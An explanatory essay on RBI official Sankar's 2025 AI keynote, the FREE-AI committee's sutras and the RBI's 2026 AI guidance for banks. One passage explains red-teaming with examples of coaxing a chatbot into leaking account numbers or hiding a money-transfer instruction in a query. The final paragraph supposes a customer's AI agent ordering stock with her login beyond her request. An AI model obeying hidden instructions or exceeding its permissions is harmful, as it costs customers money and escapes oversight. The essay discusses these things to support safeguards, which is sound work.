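He spent even less time on superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond that of humans. Near the start of the keynote he quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said in 2016 that powerful AI would be either "the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity". Sankar then mentioned the hope that AI could end poverty and disease, and the fear, which he attributed to unnamed AI experts, that "human existence is irrelevant once machines achieve superintelligence". He said he did not intend to dwell on these possibilities, and took from them only the "limited point" that people need to use AI responsibly.

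## The safeguards he proposes and his view of regulation

Most of the safeguards in the 2025 keynote are checks that banks would run on their own AI systems. Sankar listed them briefly and did not specify how often banks should run them, what counts as passing, or what happens to a bank that skips one. The FREE-AI Committee's report for the RBI (2025) supplies some of the detail.

### Tests, audits and barriers

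A stress test runs a model on conditions it has rarely or never been run on before. A lender could cut every applicant's income by a fifth in the input data and see whether predicted defaults rise by a believable amount. If they hardly change, the model would probably fail in a recession. Such tests are limited to the scenarios somebody thought of.

Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, widens the search for flaws. A tester might question a chatbot in odd ways to see if it leaks account numbers from its training data, or hide an instruction to transfer money inside a routine query. The RBI committee wanted red-teaming at least every six months for medium- and high-risk systems, and before launch for the rest.

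Explainability tools estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision. If a lender refuses the vegetable seller a loan, the tool might show that late electricity payments mattered most but that her neighbourhood counted too, which would be a warning of bias. Many of these tools only approximate a complicated model, so a clear explanation can still be wrong.

Independent audits can find problems that a model's builders have reason to overlook, such as a bank releasing a different version from the one it tested. Privacy by design prevents harm earlier, by limiting the data a system collects. If a lending app never collects a borrower's contact list, nobody can steal the list from the app or use it to shame her into paying. Sankar also suggested exploring digital watermarks for AI-generated content. These would help identify content from tools that add them, but a fraudster can use a tool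 that doesn't.

He wanted to ringfence critical institutions and infrastructure from "untested or poorly governed AI deployments", but did not say how. One option is to run a new fraud model alongside a payment system for a few months and record which payments it would have blocked, before letting it block any. Staff would then see its false alarms without delaying any payments.

Some faults appear only after launch, so Sankar also called for continuous monitoring. The committee suggested that people recheck a sample of a model's decisions, perhaps 1 per cent. For a bank that makes 10,000 decisions a month, that means rechecking 100. If the model gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and staff recognise every mistake they see, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 2 per cent of decisions wrong, the chance is 87 per cent, so the sample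 would probably reveal a general decline. With 0.1 per cent wrong, the chance is only about 10 per cent, so the sample would usually miss these rarer errors, although they affect ten customers a month.

Sankar proposed building in checks at every stage, from the first idea to daily use, which he called "safety by design". He thought that adding them after something had gone wrong would be inadequate and possibly destabilising. It is certainly more expensive, because a lender that finds a bias in its training data a year after launch has to trace everyone it wrongly refused as well as correct the data.

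### Who owns a decision

Sankar's clearest rule in the keynote is that AI "can inform decisions, but it cannot own them", so accountability stays with people and with the institutions that use AI.

Sankar's rule seems to let a bank automate decisions as long as it remains responsible for them. The word "inform" suggests that a person makes every final decision, but he evidently accepted some automation. He spoke of "every decision automated" as something that should strengthen customers' confidence, and he supported a platform to score payments in real time, though nobody can review 660 million payments a day. The rule doesn't specify which decisions need a human, whereas the committee would allow autonomous AI for some routine, low-risk tasks and keep human oversight for the others.

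### The committee and its sutras

The RBI set up the committee on 26 December 2024. Its chair was Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer science professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and its eight members included people from HDFC Bank, Microsoft India and the government's IT ministry. Sankar was not a member, but the committee thanked him for his "vision, insights, and valuable perspectives". The committee's report contains seven sutras and 26 recommendations.

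| Sutra | What the committee meant | Sankar's use of it in the keynote |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | AI should strengthen public trust in finance | Put it at the core |
| People First | People have final authority and can override AI | Kept the idea that technology serves people, but did not mention overrides |
| Innovation over Restraint | Other things being equal, prefer responsible innovation to caution | Credited it to the report and coupled it with fairness and accountability |
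| Fairness and Equity | AI should not discriminate and should widen access | Mentioned fairness in outcomes |
| Accountability | Firms that deploy AI answer for its results, however autonomous it is | Turned it into his rule about owning decisions |
| Understandable by Design | Firms should understand the results of their AI and make disclosures | Wanted decisions explainable to regulators and consumers |
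| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | AI should be secure, robust and energy-efficient | Stressed safety and resilience "above all" and left out energy |

On explainability he asked for more than the sutra does. A bank's engineers may understand a result that they can't explain to a borrower.

He did not take up the committee's most lenient proposals. Under one, a lender would always have to compensate customers for harm, but a first failure would not automatically bring full supervisory action if the lender had followed the prescribed safeguards. This would give firms a reason to report faults early, but it would also weaken the deterrent against a first failure, which could be very large. Another would ease compliance for small AI-driven loans, for example those under 100,000 rupees, though the committee insisted on keeping basic safeguards. The vegetable seller's loan would qualify,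 and she might get it sooner, but she is also the kind of borrower least able to contest a bad decision.

Sankar set out a three-phase plan without dates. In the short term, institutions would train staff, raise awareness and introduce basic risk frameworks. In the medium term, the sutras would guide practice and the industry would write its own codes. In the long term, India could become a trusted global hub for responsible AI in finance. He closed with five slogans, the "5Ts", which add no new safeguard: trust, transparency, training, technology for good, and togetherness, by which he meant cooperation between regulators, industry, academics and foreign partners.

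### Rigid rules and unchecked adoption

Sankar argued that overly rigid rules would discourage experiments and leave AI as "a tool deployed only by the largest players". He did not explain why, but the reason is presumably cost. If a rule required tests and audits that cost 10 million rupees a year, a bank that makes 5 million loans a year would pay 2 rupees per loan. A co-operative bank that makes 5,000 would pay 2,000 rupees per loan, a tenth of what the vegetable seller wants to borrow.

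The argument is sound, but rules are not the main reason small lenders lag now. Flexible rules may stop the gap from widening, but they won't close it. The RBI committee found a clear divide between large and small institutions when existing rules covered AI only in a general way, and attributed it to limited capacity, a weak business case and the cost of infrastructure. In the RBI's more detailed survey, which leaned towards larger firms, 85 per cent of respondents wanted a regulatory framework.

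Sankar's other proposals address the gap more directly. He wanted sandboxes where firms can test products safely, open digital infrastructure, and access to good data. The committee also proposed shared computing power that small lenders could rent, and suggested that the RBI consider an initial fund of 50 billion rupees.

His opposite worry was that unchecked adoption, especially in high-impact areas, would create weaknesses that are "invisible until they snowball into crises". One way to address both concerns is to make the rules stricter as the possible harm grows. The committee gave summarising documents as an example of low risk, a customer chatbot as medium risk, and deciding on loans as high risk. This approach works less well for weaknesses that firms share, since a hundred small lenders that each look harmless may all rent the same credit model.

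### From slowing change to encouraging it

Four years earlier, in his September 2021 speech, Sankar had instead emphasized slowing change, which he said was "often the best way to ensure customer protection". He accepted that critics would call this stifling innovation, but argued that regulators had to give the financial system time to adapt until the law caught up. As an example, he cited the requirement for a second proof of identity in digital payments, which the industry had resisted about a decade earlier but everyone now called a success.

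By December 2022, Sankar wanted more than a slower pace, saying that a regulator had to control "the manner and pace" at which finance absorbs new technology. Cryptocurrencies had lost more than two-thirds of their value since May. His main target was decentralised finance, which uses blockchains to offer financial services without banks, and he said that letting it loose on financial institutions would be "an unacceptable gamble".

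He also defended the principle of "same activity, same regulation". The RBI had recently clarified that firms could not load prepaid wallets from credit lines, because that let them do a licensed business without a licence. The principle extends easily to AI, since a lender that uses a model does the same thing as one that uses loan officers and should owe borrowers the same fair treatment. It helps less with dangers that loan officers never posed, such as making the same error thousands of times in an afternoon. In 2021 Sankar had allowed an exception for bigtech, where he thought rules for the whole firm might work better than rules for each activity.

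The September 2023 speech mixes Sankar's older and newer language. He still gave regulation a crucial role in "managing the pace of change", but he also praised innovation with guardrails and wanted the industry to regulate itself more. In the 2025 keynote, he no longer recommended slowing anything down, and his concern with pace remains mainly in the phased plan. He presented regulators mainly as supporters and supervisors of innovation.

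The phrase "Innovation over restraint" does not clearly show that Sankar changed his mind, because it is the committee's and he attributed it to the report. The full sutra is also milder than its title. It prefers responsible innovation only when all other things are equal, so it gives no reason to hurry if a new credit model might harm a group of borrowers and nobody has checked. That is compatible with the caution Sankar expressed in 2021.

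His emphasis did shift, however. He said the balance was "not only about restraint" but also about actively encouraging innovation. This is probably partly because his subject had changed. In 2022 he was resisting technology that could bypass banks and their regulator, while in 2025 he was discussing a tool that regulated banks would use themselves. He had also supported innovation in 2022, when he listed encouraging it first among three principles of regulation, ahead of avoiding disruption and protecting customers. By 2025 he was less worried about the speed of change, at least for AI, but he kept the conditions he attached to it.

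### Can the industry write its own rules?

Sankar's support for industry codes is harder to reconcile with his earlier views. In the 2025 keynote he called it "equally critical" to encourage codes of conduct and self-regulation alongside official oversight. In 2022 he had said that market forces were "unsuited to protect consumer interest in the absence of regulation", and cited derivatives and the setting of Libor, a benchmark interest rate that banks had manipulated.

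The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because he wanted the codes in addition to regulation. But the 2022 speech also contains evidence against trusting industry bodies. Sankar complained that firms and even their associations opposed protective rules, such as those on recurring payments, by claiming customers would find them inconvenient. In a survey he cited, more than 80 per cent of customers had welcomed the recurring payment rules.

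In 2023 he argued for self-regulation on the grounds that people in the industry understand its practices best and can therefore write and enforce common rules. But they also know best where to leave gaps in those rules. An industry code is most likely to work when one firm's misconduct hurts the others, as when a scandal at one lending app scares customers away from all of them. It is least likely to work against hidden harms, such as a biased model refusing a borrower, because the borrower doesn't know the model was biased, so the lender's reputation doesn't suffer and its competitors have little reason to act. Codes would be useful for model policies for small lenders or a common format for reporting AI failures, but dealing with bias requires an outside regulator with access to the data.

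The RBI has kept to this mixed approach. It recognised a first self-regulatory organisation for fintech in 2024, and Malhotra announced a second, the United FinTech Forum, in September 2026.

### What the RBI has done since

As of early December 2026, the RBI does not appear to have issued binding rules specifically for AI. The closest is its guidance on model risk, which it released as a draft on 24 June and finalised on 3 December (RBI, 2026). The draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (RBI, 2026), sets out what institutions "should" do, and the RBI's Directions override it wherever the two conflict. Supervisors would presumably question a bank that ignored it, but the bank would not necessarily have broken a rule.

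Binding rules that don't mention AI can still apply to it. The committee noted, for example, that the RBI's digital lending rules require lenders to assess borrowers in a way that others can audit. A lender using an opaque model could breach that requirement.

The June draft turns many of Sankar's general proposals into specific instructions. Banks should test AI under stress and against manipulation, check it for unfair treatment and keep a way to switch it off. They should also red-team it, particularly if it deals with customers or generates content. Customers should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to ask for a person. The RBI is more flexible than Sankar was on explainability, since it lets a bank use a model it can't fully explain if the bank adds stronger tests and limits. The RBI also tells banks to consider their dependence on a few model providers, which Sankar had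 left out.

The final version of the guidance keeps the emphasis on human control, according to EconoTimes, and requires approval from the board's risk committee for high-risk models. The RBI cited the committee's report and a 2024 draft that predates Sankar's keynote, so the guidance should not be credited to the speech. The RBI also said that further requirements for AI might follow, but gave no timetable.

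A separate proposal covers the data that models learn from. ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026) reports that the July draft would require each institution to have a board-level data committee and a single authoritative source for each item of data.

In 2026, Sankar's colleagues have mostly repeated his position with more urgency and detail. In August, Malhotra (2026), in *Winning in the AI Era*, told bankers that the RBI had deliberately chosen principles over rigid rules. He also gave them immediate priorities, including listing every AI system they use, even those inside suppliers' products. Sankar had not asked for such a list, but most of his safeguards depend on one, because a bank can't test a model it doesn't know it has. A month later, Malhotra said that regulation stays light while an innovation is new and its risks are contained, and tightens when it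 becomes a systemic risk or affects consumer conduct. In 2021, by contrast, Sankar would have slowed change from the start. Malhotra also said the RBI was still working on a comprehensive AI governance framework.

Sankar's successor, Jain, gave a different reason for avoiding detailed early rules. In *Emerging Technologies in Finance*, Jain (2026) argued that regulators who act too early may write rules for technology that they don't yet understand, or that changes before the rules take effect. If they act too late, the technology may already be deeply embedded. Sankar had worried about who could afford to comply, but Jain's concern about what regulators know would apply even if every lender could.

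In April, Swaminathan refined the demand for explanations by distinguishing what different groups need. Customers need a clear reason for a decision, managers need to know the model's limits, and supervisors need confidence that they can audit the model. This is more practical than asking for one explanation that suits everybody.

Swaminathan has also raised a problem that Sankar's rule about ownership doesn't solve. Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) reports his speech, which the RBI posted on 7 December, about AI agents that act for customers. If the vegetable seller asks an assistant to review her spending and it orders stock with her login, the bank sees a valid payment. Sankar held the institution that deploys AI responsible, but here the customer deployed it. Swaminathan wants institutions to establish what an agent may do, enforce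 those limits and let customers withdraw permission. The report does not specify who should bear the loss if the agent oversteps.
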